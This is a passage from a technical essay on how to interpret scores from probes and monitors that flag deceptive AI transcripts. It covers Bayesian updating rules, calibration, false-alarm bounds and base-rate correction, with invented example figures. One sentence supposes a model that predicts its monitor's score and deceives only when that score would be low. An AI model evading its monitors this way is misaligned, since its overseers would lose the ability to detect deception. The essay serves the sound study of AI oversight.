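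By the same conversion, observers who all adopt a displayed 0.8 would be treating the score as evidence of different strengths, depending on their priors. An observer who starts at 1.19% would be treating it as evidence of 332 to 1 for deception, and one who starts at 30% as evidence of about 9 to 1. One who was already 90% sure that the transcript was deceptive would have to drop to 80%, as if the score were evidence of honesty. Jeffrey has no difficulty with this, because he takes 0.8 to be the probability that a particular person reached, and people with different priors would reach different probabilities. But a display shows everyone the same 0.8, which is a serious problem for a plan to copy the number from it.

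Peng and colleagues describe a related difference between a ratio and a probability. Once the observer has entered a ratio of 4 to 1, nothing they learn later changes it, but the next piece of evidence about D may change a probability of 0.8 for D.

### Which statement calls for which rule

Munk and colleagues complain that most researchers who compared the rules before them were reluctant to say when each one is appropriate. They propose choosing the rule by the form of the statement that conveys the uncertain evidence, taken literally. The examples in this table adapt their scheme to transcripts.

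| What the statement gives | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The category itself | "This transcript is deceptive." | Conditionalization |
| A probability for the category | "This transcript is deceptive with probability 0.8." | Jeffrey's rule |
| How the categories are distributed for one fixed state of the thing to be inferred | "Of this model's transcripts, 20% are deceptive." | Distributional evidence |
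| A likelihood ratio | "This reading is four times as likely if the transcript is deceptive." | Virtual evidence |

Tolpin and colleagues introduced distributional evidence in 2021. In this method, the observer treats the whole distribution as the observation and judges each hypothesis by how well it would explain that distribution, much as if they had seen a large sample.

Munk and colleagues propose the scheme as a way to interpret evidence and deny that it is a fundamental truth. One of their examples shows why interpretation is difficult. A student times a falling ball to estimate gravity and writes down "0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05". This could mean that the true time is probably within about 0.05 seconds of 0.5, which calls for Jeffrey's rule. Or it could mean that the stopwatch definitely showed 0.5 and that its readings scatter around the true time by about 0.05 seconds, which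 calls for virtual evidence.

The choice between Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence matters most when the observer had firm expectations beforehand. In an earlier version of the paper, Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) apply both rules to an unknown quantity, with bell-shaped uncertainty throughout. When the prior is centred on 1 and the reading is 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, Jeffrey's rule puts the estimate at about 1.9 and virtual evidence puts it at about 1.5. When the prior's standard deviation is ten times the reading's, the two rules give almost identical results. The standing example of deception is like the first case because the observer was confident that the transcript was honest, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the reading replaces that confidence or is weighed against it.

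Taken literally, the guideline would give a poor answer for some monitors. An observer following it would apply Jeffrey's rule when a language model writes "I am 80% confident that this transcript is deceptive." But Jeffrey's rule is right only if the observer accepts the statement as true, and a language model can write that sentence whether or not 80% is a sensible figure. An observer who doesn't know whether to trust the statement can instead condition on the fact that the monitor wrote it, as they would condition on a stopwatch reading.

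Jeffrey's weighted average does fit reports about a population. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, relate the two rules to whether someone wants to learn about an individual or a population. If an audit establishes that 80% of a large batch of transcripts are deceptive, an observer who draws one at random should assign a probability of 0.8 that it is deceptive, whatever they expected before the audit.

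### When the observer doubts the probe

The alarm's ratio of 73.2 assumes that the probe works as well on this transcript as it did in testing. Suppose the observer gives that only an 80% chance and thinks that otherwise the probe is useless here and flags 5% of everything, deceptive or not. They don't need a new rule. They average each error rate over the two possibilities:

- P(alarm given D) = 0.8 × 73.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 59.6%
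- P(alarm given not-D) = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

The ratio falls from 73 to 33. The probability that the transcript is deceptive after an alarm falls from 47% to 28%, and the probability of a hidden aim falls from 8.3% to 5.4%.

The alarm is also evidence about whether the probe works. A working probe would flag only 1.9% of all transcripts and a useless one 5%, so the alarm lowers the chance that the probe is working from 80% to 60%. The final answers are 47% for a working probe and 1.19% for a useless one, and weighting them by 60% and 40% gives the correct 28%. Weighting them by the original 80% and 20% gives 38%, which is too high because it leaves out the update about the probe.

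How the probe might fail matters as much as its chance of failing. The table uses the same 80% chance that the probe works throughout, and varies only how the probe would behave if it didn't work.

| What the probe does if it doesn't work | Alarm's likelihood ratio | P(D) after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 73 | 47% |
| Flags 5% of everything | 33 | 28% |
| Flags everything | 3.8 | 4.4% |

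If a broken probe never flags anything, an alarm proves that the probe isn't broken, so doubt about the probe doesn't change how strong the alarm is as evidence. The doubt does matter when no alarm sounds, because a silent probe might be broken. If a broken probe flags everything, an alarm is hardly evidence. Doubt also limits how strong the evidence from an alarm can be. Even if a working probe never gave a false alarm, the 5% in the middle row would keep the ratio below 60.

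#### Small test sets

An observer who trusts that the probe behaves as it did in testing may still be unsure of its error rates because the test set was small. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to give each rate a Beta distribution, which is defined over the numbers from 0 to 1. If every rate seemed equally likely before testing and the probe then flagged k of n test cases, the result is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), whose mean is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Only the mean matters for a single new reading because, as before, the probability of an alarm is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities.

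The effect is greatest for the false-positive rate because it is small and the observer divides by it. If the measured rate of 1% came from one false alarm in 100 honest transcripts, the mean of the Beta distribution is 2/102, or almost 2%. With the true-positive rate still at 73.2%, the ratio falls to 37 and P(D) after an alarm to 31%. If the 1% came from ten false alarms in 1,000 transcripts, the mean is 1.1% and P(D) is 45%. When a probe raises no false alarms in 100 honest transcripts, the Beta distribution gives a ratio of about 75, whereas simple division would give an infinite one.

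With one false alarm in 100, 95% of the distribution for the true false-alarm rate lies between 0.24% and 5.4%. P(D) after an alarm would be 79% at the bottom of that range and 14% at the top. The observer's estimate of P(D) for this transcript is still 31%, but more testing could change it a lot.

The starting assumption also matters when there is so little data. Treating every rate as equally likely means assuming, before testing, that a false-positive rate near 90% is as plausible as one near 1%. A common alternative, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. It gives a mean false-positive rate of 1.5% and raises the answer from 31% to 37%.

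### When the ratio is a guess

The likelihood view depends on its ratios being accurate, but people sometimes make them up. An observer who wants to end up at 80% can always choose a ratio that gets them there. An online comment, *Why can’t virtual evidence messages be part of the event space*, discusses a neighbour who phones to say that the burglar alarm has gone off. Pearl's method treats the call as virtual evidence about the alarm. The comment proposes treating the call itself as an event and doing an ordinary Bayesian update on it.

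For probes, this proposal is better than virtual evidence alone whenever the observer has the test data to follow it. The observer needs virtual evidence only when the likelihood ratio comes from someone else or when they can't describe what they are responding to. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* uses Pearl's method to specify uncertain evidence without first recasting it as certain evidence in a larger space of possibilities.

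A reviewer may find it easier to guess the likelihood ratio than the posterior. To estimate the ratio for a transcript that seems evasive, they have to judge how much more common such evasiveness is in deceptive transcripts than in honest ones. To estimate the posterior, which Jeffrey's rule takes as input, they would also have to account for how rare deception is, in their head and without showing the steps.

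Stating a guessed ratio also makes it possible to check how much the conclusion depends on it. If the observer thinks the ratio for a reading is between 5 and 50, P(D) is between 6% and 38%. The observer can conclude little more than that deception remains less likely than not, since reaching even odds would take a ratio above 83.

Honest transcripts are plentiful, so a developer can measure a deception probe's false-positive rate on many of them. The true-positive rate is harder to measure because it requires deceptive transcripts, and Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers have examples they can label with confidence. An observer may therefore have a good estimate of the ratio's denominator but little more than a guess for its numerator. But the true-positive rate can't exceed 100%, so with a false-positive rate of 1% the alarm's ratio can't exceed 100, and P(D) after an alarm can't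 exceed 55%, no matter how good the probe is at catching deception.

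## The frequency view: a score must be checked against how often it is right

On the frequency view, an observer should judge a probe's score by its record, because a probe has no beliefs that the observer could adopt as they might adopt a colleague's. If about 80% of the transcripts that scored 0.8 turned out to be deceptive, the observer can treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% probability of deception. If only 12% did, they should treat it as a 12% probability.

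The frequency view is concerned with the share of transcripts scoring 0.8 that are deceptive, rather than the share of deceptive transcripts that score 0.8, which is used in the likelihood view. In the invented test data behind the likelihood ratio of 12, a million transcripts would include 714 deceptive and 4,941 non-deceptive ones with scores between 0.75 and 0.85. Of the transcripts in that range, 12.6% are deceptive, the same figure the observer got earlier by combining the ratio with a prior of 1.19%. The two methods agree whenever the prior equals the base rate in the population.

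### Measuring calibration

Write S for the score, and let Y be 1 if the transcript is deceptive and 0 if it is not. A probe is calibrated in a population if

P(Y = 1 given S = s) = s, for every score s that it returns.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. The paper stresses that calibration depends on the distribution of cases, so a grader could be calibrated on maths problems but badly calibrated on summaries.

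A reliability diagram is the usual way to check. The tester sorts the scores into bands and plots one point per band, with the band's mean score on the horizontal axis and its share of positive cases on the vertical axis. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between each band's mean score and its share of positives, weighted by the number of cases in the band. The table shows the calculation for the running example, with invented mean scores.

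| Score | Share of all transcripts | Mean score | Share deceptive | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 98.1% | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.80 | 12.6% | 67.4 | 0.38 |
| Above 0.85 | 1.3% | 0.95 | 61.8% | 33.2 | 0.43 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 1.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 1.5 points, even though a score of 0.8 is off by 67 points. ECE averages the error over all transcripts, and almost all of them are in the lowest band, so the scores high enough to prompt action barely affect it. Afrin and Shihab add that ECE depends on the choice of bands and can be substantially biased.

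*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) points out that if a forecaster is uncalibrated, some losing bets look favourable. Because of the gap at 0.8, someone who took that score literally might pay 80p for a bet that returns £1 if the transcript is deceptive, and would lose 67p on average.

### Repairing the scores

A developer can correct the scores with labelled transcripts that played no part in training the probe. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve:

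new score = σ(a × log(s / (1 − s)) + b).

The developer chooses a and b to minimise log loss, a penalty that grows as the new scores give less probability to the true labels. In the running example, a = 1.55 and b = −4.08 would turn 0.80 into 12.6% and 0.95 into 61.8%, as required. But they would turn 0.01 into about 0.001%, although 0.3% of the low-scoring transcripts are deceptive. Platt scaling has only two numbers to adjust, so it can't match all three bands, and a real fit would be a compromise.

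Temperature scaling is an even simpler method that sets b to zero and divides the log odds by a single number T. It can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so no value of T would turn a score of 0.8 into a probability of 12.6%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability of deception. The developer sorts the labelled transcripts by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has a larger share of deceptive transcripts. Suppose six transcripts, from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second is deceptive and the next two are not, so these three merge into a group with a share of one third. The resulting probabilities are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1, and the probability of 1 is based on only two transcripts. Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising relationship between score and probability,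 but it needs more data than Platt scaling.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing correction to a probe's scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves their order. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence of calibration, and the correction doesn't make the probe any better at separating deceptive transcripts from honest ones.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful either. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. Likewise, a probe that returns 1.19% for every transcript in the running example has an ECE of zero but detects nothing. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, distinguishes it from a useful probe. The constant forecast scores 0.0118, while the real probe, with each band corrected to its true share, scores 0.0069 (lower is better). Afrin and Shihab rely mainly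 on the Brier score and log loss for this reason.

Calibration for D is also not enough to determine what to believe about a hidden aim. That step needs rigidity too, which Humpherys and Jones treat as a separate requirement.

### From a frequency to a credence

Some people who check scores against frequencies also want a probability for a particular transcript. To get one, they need a principle that turns a fact about a group into a degree of belief about one member. The usual model is the Principal Principle, which Lewis introduces with a coin toss in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*.

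If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, you should be 50% confident of heads. That holds even if you know that the coin landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, since those tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance. A reliable witness who saw the coin land is different, because their report bears on the outcome directly. Lewis calls such evidence inadmissible. His principle is

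C(A given X and E) = x,

where C is any reasonable initial set of credences, X says that the chance of A is x, and E is admissible evidence. Someone unsure of the chance averages over the possibilities. If you give 27% to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35% and 51% to a chance of 80%, you should be 62% confident of heads.

A calibration figure is a frequency, though, and Lewis says his principle concerns chance in the single case. Chances also change over time. In another of his examples, a walker in a labyrinth has some chance of reaching the centre by noon, and if they get there in time, the chance is 100% from then on. A finished transcript is likewise already deceptive or not, so on this account its chance of being deceptive is 100% or 0%, and the observer doesn't know which.

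The observer can get a genuine chance by drawing a transcript at random from those that scored about 0.8. Before the draw, the chance of picking a deceptive one is 12.6%, and the observer should keep that credence afterwards if they learn nothing more about the transcript. If they read it or find out which task it came from, they have new evidence and should update their credence on it.

#### The reference class problem

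An observer almost always knows more about a transcript than its score. Suppose a transcript scores about 0.8, comes from an email task, and was written by a model under study. Of all transcripts with that score, 12.6% are deceptive, but the rate is 30% among those from email tasks and 4% among those from that model. The observer could compare the transcript only with others that match it on every known detail, but there might not be any.

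*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes the same difficulty, known as the reference class problem, for an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer could count deaths among people of her age and blood pressure, or also consider her weight, job and vaccinations, and would usually get different answers. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes "groupist" accounts of probability, for which this problem arises directly, from "individualist" ones. According to *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), Dawid finds no conclusive basis for choosing the reference class.

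*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) criticises the step from group to individual. In debates about fair risk scores, people often argue that a score calibrated within each group means the same thing for every individual. The paper calls it a familiar fallacy to treat a group's frequency as relevant to someone merely because they belong to the group. This objection is strong when the observer knows other relevant facts about the case, but weaker when the observer has drawn the case at random and knows only its score, since they then have no reason to single it out from the rest.

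Roth and colleagues offer a partial remedy for disagreements between models. Suppose two probes are equally accurate overall but often disagree. The tester collects a large set of transcripts on which one probe gives higher scores than the other, say 30% against 10% on average, and labels a sample. If 12% are deceptive, the first probe's scores are clearly too high on that set, and the tester lowers them by 18 points. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process must end, and when it does, the two probes agree about almost every transcript.

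The procedure guarantees agreement but does not guarantee truth. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. We could not use any weather record to tell the two worlds apart. They also imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the final models still disagree. They can't say what Kasey's true probability is, but because such cases are rare, a panel of experts could examine each one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions without solving it for an individual.

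#### Dawid's theorem

In 1982 Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian who makes a long series of forecasts, learning each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of eventually being calibrated. A Bayesian might therefore think a separate check is unnecessary. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, explains the later, stronger version with forecasts of snow. The forecaster is certain that the average difference between forecast and outcome will shrink to zero over all days, over even-numbered days, over days with a forecast above 90%, and over any other selection of days that a computer could make from the record so far and the current forecast.

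That certainty comes from the forecaster's own prior, so it is no evidence that the prior is sensible. Any forecaster would be miscalibrated if it snowed exactly when the forecast chance of snow was below 50%, because snow would always follow a low forecast and never a high one. A model could make its monitor miscalibrated in the same way if it could predict the monitor's score and deceived users only when that score would be low.

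Belot proves that failure of calibration is typical among data sequences, in a topological sense that doesn't weight sequences by probability. He worries that the Bayesian account of rationality therefore requires people to be certain they will succeed at a task where failure is typical, though he sees no special problem for practical statisticians.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) concludes that a coherent Bayesian may learn something about the events from poor calibration but can never be persuaded by it to change their method of inference. An observer whose 80% forecasts come true 12% of the time can learn from this only if they had already given some probability to the probe being unreliable, as the earlier observer did by allowing a 20% chance that it was broken. Someone watching a probe also rarely finds out whether a transcript was deceptive, so the feedback that Dawid's theorem assumes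 is mostly missing.

### Bounding false alarms

Other frequency-based methods limit how often a procedure errs over many cases, without estimating the probability that a particular transcript is deceptive. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies two such methods to monitors that score a model's output step by step and raise an alarm as soon as one score crosses a threshold. The paper mainly controls the false-alarm risk, P(alarm given safe), where "safe" describes the whole output.

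#### Conformal risk control

The simpler method is conformal risk control. The tester takes n safe transcripts and counts how many, k, would raise an alarm at a given threshold. For a monitor whose scores rise with suspicion, they then choose the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable risk. To see why this works, put a new safe transcript among the n old ones and rank all n + 1 by their highest score. If they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. With the threshold set at the highest score that didn't raise an alarm, the new transcript raises one only if it is among the top k + 1, which has a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 1).

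With 100 safe transcripts and a limit of 5%, the tester can accept four false alarms. But the 5% limit is guaranteed only on average over the sets of transcripts the tester might have drawn. If the transcripts are independent, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of those sets.

#### The high-probability version

The stricter method limits how often that happens. The tester calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose bound is at most ε. If the bound has a 95% confidence level, the true rate at the chosen threshold is at most ε for at least 95% of the test sets they might have drawn. An exact version of this calculation allows only one false alarm in the 100 transcripts, instead of four.

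Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest test set for which any such threshold exists. The most cautious threshold that the data can support is the highest score among the m safe cases. Imagine the score that exactly 5% of all safe cases exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all m test cases fell below that score. Each does so with a probability of 95%, so if they are independent the probability for all of them is 0.95^m. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%:

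0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

The tester therefore needs at least 59 independent safe cases. A 10% limit requires 29, and the 1% false-positive rate in the running example would require 299.

This guarantee depends on the cases being independent, and Gao notes that exchangeability isn't enough. Ten attempts at the same task are not ten independent cases. The false alarm rate also depends on whether alarms are counted per step, per output or per task. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm on each safe task, each with a probability of 5%, about 40% of safe tasks will trigger at least one. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this within a single output by counting alarms per output instead of per step.

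In the experiments, both methods kept false alarms within the limits, but the number of bad outputs they caught depended on the score. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model attempted maths problems and the false-alarm limit was around 30%, monitors using a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. Monitors using the Mistral model's own token probabilities caught about half.

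A bound on false alarms does not constrain the true-positive rate, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. One of Gao's probes, for agents that read malicious instructions hidden in tool results, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, too few for the procedure to set a threshold even at a 10% limit, and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. Schirmer and colleagues can instead use unsafe examples to bound P(no alarm given unsafe), but this causes more false alarms.

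#### What the bound says about an alarm

The bound limits P(alarm given safe), which is easy to confuse with P(safe given alarm). In the running example, 988,100 of a million transcripts are not deceptive, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 49,405 false alarms. Even if the probe caught all 11,900 deceptive transcripts, only 19% of its alarms would be correct, far below the 95% that someone might infer from "at most 5% false alarms".

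The bound is useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire. Deciding whether to withdraw a particular model after one alarm also requires a base rate or a prior, which this method alone does not provide.

### Estimating how common deception is

Frequencies are at their best when the question is about a population. If π is the share of deceptive transcripts in a batch, then

share flagged = true-positive rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π).

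Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose the probe flags 3% of a new batch of transcripts. If its true-positive rate is 73.2% and its false-positive rate is 1%, the estimated share of deceptive transcripts is (3% − 1%) / (73.2% − 1%), or 2.8%. This calculation doesn't require a prior or a decision about which flagged transcripts are deceptive.

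The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the false-positive rate is actually 3%, false alarms explain every flag and the estimate falls to zero. A small test set can't rule that out. When a probe raised one false alarm in 100 honest transcripts, the plausible range for its false-positive rate ran from 0.24% to 5.4%. The estimated share of deceptive transcripts in the new batch is 3.8% at the bottom of that range and negative at the top, where false alarms alone should have produced more flags than the probe raised.

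A larger batch doesn't help much. With 10,000 transcripts, chance variation in the number flagged moves the estimate by only about half a percentage point either way. Only more labelled honest transcripts would reduce the uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

### Choosing the population is a judgement

A subjectivist can reply that using frequencies still requires personal opinion, because somebody has to decide which past transcripts are relevantly similar to the new one. Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, which is the same kind of judgement that Diaconis and Zabell's observer made in treating the order of three trials as uninformative. A different observer might reasonably think that transcripts from a new model, or from a model that has learned about the probe, are not exchangeable with the old ones.

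The choice is a judgement, but evidence can count against it. Gao set a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, then saw 14 false alarms in 75 safe test cases. If those cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of that many false alarms would have been below 0.2%, so Gao concluded that the distributions differed. This test needs labelled cases from the new population, which an observer with a single unfamiliar transcript doesn't have.

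Subjectivists have a similar problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability all face variants of it. An observer who conditions on an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 73.2 avoids asking how often alarms are correct, but has still chosen a reference class, because that figure came from one test set and another could have given a different one.

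## Does the reported probability already contain a base rate?

Jeffrey's rule turned a displayed 0.8 into a 13.6% chance of a hidden aim, and virtual evidence turned it into 1.5%. Which answer is right depends mostly on the population in which the probe's scores are calibrated, because a calibrated score reflects how common deception is in that population. A score of 0.8 already accounts for the rarity of deception if the scores are calibrated on the observer's own traffic, but not if they are calibrated on a training set in which half of the examples are deceptive.

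### How the training set's base rate gets into the score

Logistic regression fits the log of the odds. When the fit is good,

w·x + b = log [f(x given D) / f(x given not-D)] + log [π / (1 − π)].

Here f is the density of the activations x in each group, and π is the share of training examples labelled deceptive. The first term is the evidence from the activations. The second is the training set's base rate, which training absorbs into the constant b.

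The recipe that Natarajan and colleagues describe uses each statement once with each instruction, so π is 50% and the second term is zero. The odds of the score then equal the likelihood ratio. A score of 0.8 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

That interpretation of 0.8 requires the probe to be calibrated on balanced data, which training doesn't guarantee. Even if every token's score were calibrated, the average over an answer's tokens might not be. In the invented test data, 6.0% of deceptive transcripts and 0.5% of the others scored around 0.8. The likelihood ratio was therefore 12, not the 4 implied by a calibrated 0.8, and on a balanced set 92% of the transcripts with that score would be deceptive. An operator with such data should start any correction from 92%. The calculations below assume a probe for which 0.8 is accurate on balanced data.

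### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose the probe is calibrated in a population with base rate π₀, and the observer's transcripts come from one with base rate π₁. If a given score has the same likelihood ratio in both, then

old odds = π₀ / (1 − π₀) × likelihood ratio

new odds = π₁ / (1 − π₁) × likelihood ratio.

Dividing the second line by the first removes the ratio:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

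In the running example, the reported probability of 0.8 gives old odds of 4. The old prior odds are 1 and the new prior odds are 0.0119 / 0.9881, so the new odds are 0.048 and the probability falls to 0.046. If a probe applies σ once to a whole transcript, the developer could make the same correction to every score by subtracting 4.42 from b.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction for any number of categories. It multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Their motivating example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so the classifier is trained on a 50% base rate that doesn't match the rate in clinics.

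Small errors in a balanced-set score can become large after correcting for the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size when the base rate changes, but the error in the probability may grow or shrink. Suppose a probe returns 0.999 on balanced data when the accurate figure is 0.99. The difference would be hard to notice in a balanced test, but at a base rate of 1.19%, 0.999 becomes 92% and 0.99 becomes 54%.

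### Two opposite mistakes

With the corrected 4.6% as the new probability of D, Jeffrey's rule gives the same 1.5% for H as Pearl's method. If the developer had instead calibrated the probe on deployment traffic in which 1.19% of transcripts are deceptive, a score of 0.8 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 332, and the correct probability of H would be 13.6%.

| Where 0.8 is calibrated | P(H) if the observer adopts 0.8 as P(D) | P(H) if the observer enters 0.8 as a ratio of 4 to 1 |
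|---|---|---|
| Balanced training set | 13.6% (too high) | 1.5% (correct) |
| Deployment traffic, 1.19% deceptive | 13.6% (correct) | 1.5% (too low) |

One mistake is to treat a balanced-set score as a posterior. An operator who does this with 1,000 transcripts that scored 0.8 expects 800 of them to be deceptive, when only about 46 are. The other mistake is to multiply the odds from a true posterior by the prior odds again, which counts the rarity of deception twice. An operator who does this with 1,000 transcripts that each have a posterior of 0.8 expects about 46 of them to be deceptive, when about 800 are.

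Jacobs argues that both rules take the base rate into account, because the results of both depend on the prior. He is right about the final result. If the prior probability of a hidden aim were 10% instead of 1%, Jeffrey's rule would turn 0.8 into 57% instead of 13.6%, because P(H given D) would be much higher. But once the observer has adopted 0.8 as the probability of D, Jeffrey's rule no longer uses the base rate of D, which is the one a balanced training set misrepresents.

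Humpherys and Jones give a hypothetical example from breast imaging in which neither population is balanced. Radiologists put some lesions in category 3 ("probably benign") and others in category 4A ("low suspicion"). A developer builds a model at a site where the ratio of category 3 to category 4A is 90 to 10, and a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40 uses it unchanged. For one image, the model returns 0.70 for category 3 and 0.30 for category 4A. The prior odds of 4A are 1 to 9 at the developer's site and 2 to 3 at the clinic. The clinic's odds are six times as high, so the correction multiplies the image's odds of 4A by six. The probabilities become 0.28 for category 3 and 0.72 for category 4A.

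The most likely category has changed, although the image and the model are the same. With cancer risks of 1% in category 3 and 6% in category 4A, the patient's risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%. (The match with the 4.6% for deception is a coincidence.) The calculation uses both rules, virtual evidence for the correction and Jeffrey's rule for the step from category to cancer. Humpherys and Jones recommend that developers state whether an output is a likelihood or a posterior and, if it is a posterior, which base rate it assumes.

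A developer who fitted a probe to labelled examples can report what share of them were deceptive. The base rate behind a language model's grade of "80 out of 100" is harder to find, because nobody fitted the grade to a set with a known share of deceptive transcripts. The grade might reflect a guess about how common deception is, or the monitor's instructions might lead it to treat deception as likely. The operator has to test the monitor on labelled transcripts before correcting its grades.

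### A test using the average score

An operator who has some idea of the base rate can check the scores without labelling a single transcript. If the probe is calibrated on the traffic, a share s of the transcripts that score s are deceptive. Adding these up over all scores gives the total share that is deceptive, so

average score over all traffic = base rate.

Medical statisticians call this kind of agreement calibration-in-the-large. *Perioperative risk scores* describes the check as comparing the average predicted risk with the overall event rate.

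A probe calibrated on balanced data will fail the check in ordinary traffic. Suppose it gives honest transcripts an average score of 0.05. Its scores must average 0.5 on the balanced set, so deceptive transcripts average 0.95. In traffic where 1.19% of transcripts are deceptive, the average is

0.0119 × 0.95 + 0.9881 × 0.05 = 6.1%,

or five times the base rate. Whenever deception is rarer than honesty, such a probe overshoots unless it gives every honest transcript a score of zero.

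The average has to cover all traffic, including the transcripts that nobody reviews. The invented probe's scores average 2.7% over a million transcripts. If the operator saved every transcript that scored above 0.75 but only one in a hundred of the others, the saved scores would average about 60%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses the same problem in medical studies that oversample patients who had the event, by weighting the sample back to the full population. In the probe example, each saved low-scoring transcript would count a hundred times.

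Failing the test shows that something is wrong, but a probe can pass and still be miscalibrated. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* lists calibration-in-the-large as the weakest of four kinds of calibration, implied by the stronger kinds. Scores that are too high in one range and too low in another can still have the correct average. The test may also miss an error if the operator knows the base rate only roughly. An operator who is sure the base rate is 1.19% would reject the invented probe's average of 2.7%, but one who finds 3% plausible would see nothing wrong, even though only 12.6% of the transcripts scoring around 0.8 are deceptive.

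#### The consistency theorem

The averaging test also follows from a theorem by Munk and colleagues about when Jeffrey's rule is consistent with the observer's existing model. By "consistent" they mean that the observer could add the reading to the model as one more variable, leave everything already in the model unchanged, and obtain the reported probabilities by ordinary conditioning. They prove that this is possible exactly when there are likelihoods P(r given C) such that, for every reading r and category C,

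q(C after r) = P(r given C) × P(C) / P(r).

P(r) is the average of P(r given C) over the categories, weighted by their prior probabilities. Multiplying both sides of Bayes' rule by P(r) and summing over all readings gives the averaging test. The left side becomes the average reported probability of C, and the right side becomes P(C), because P(r given C) sums to 1 over all readings. This is also Huttegger's requirement that the prior be an average of the possible posteriors.

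Munk and colleagues add two necessary but not sufficient conditions. One applies when a reading gives independent probabilities for several quantities at once. The other is that the variance left after a reading can't, on average, exceed the variance before it.

They say the main condition is usually intractable to check. For a single category such as D, it is easy, because the operator can record how often each score occurs and take the average. But consistency requires only that suitable likelihoods exist, not that real transcripts follow them. Virtual evidence is always consistent because it starts from likelihoods, even if an observer enters a likelihood ratio that is badly wrong.

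When the condition fails, Munk and colleagues suggest either changing the model or getting compatible data. For the operator, changing the model could mean accepting that the base rate of deception is higher than 1.19%. The operator can't tell from the average alone whether the scores or the assumed base rate is wrong.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The correction needs a base rate for the new population, and for deception there may be no reliable figure. Saerens and colleagues estimate one from unlabelled cases. Their procedure takes the training set's base rate as its first guess and corrects every score for it. It then uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for 90% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones, and 0.1 for the rest. If 1.19% of the new traffic is deceptive, the guesses run 50%,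 19%, 9.6%, 6.4% and on down towards 1.19%. Because the procedure stops when the average corrected score matches the guess, the corrected scores pass the averaging test automatically, and the test can't independently check them.

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to sets in which one class made up 10%. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7% on average. Using this estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true base rate. The same error of 4.7 percentage points would be serious for something as rare as deception. If an operator estimated a base rate of 5.9% when the truth was 1.19%, a balanced-set score of 0.8 would become an adjusted probability of 20% instead of 4.6%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which addresses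 the same problem, warns that classifiers often give overconfident probabilities and need calibrating first.

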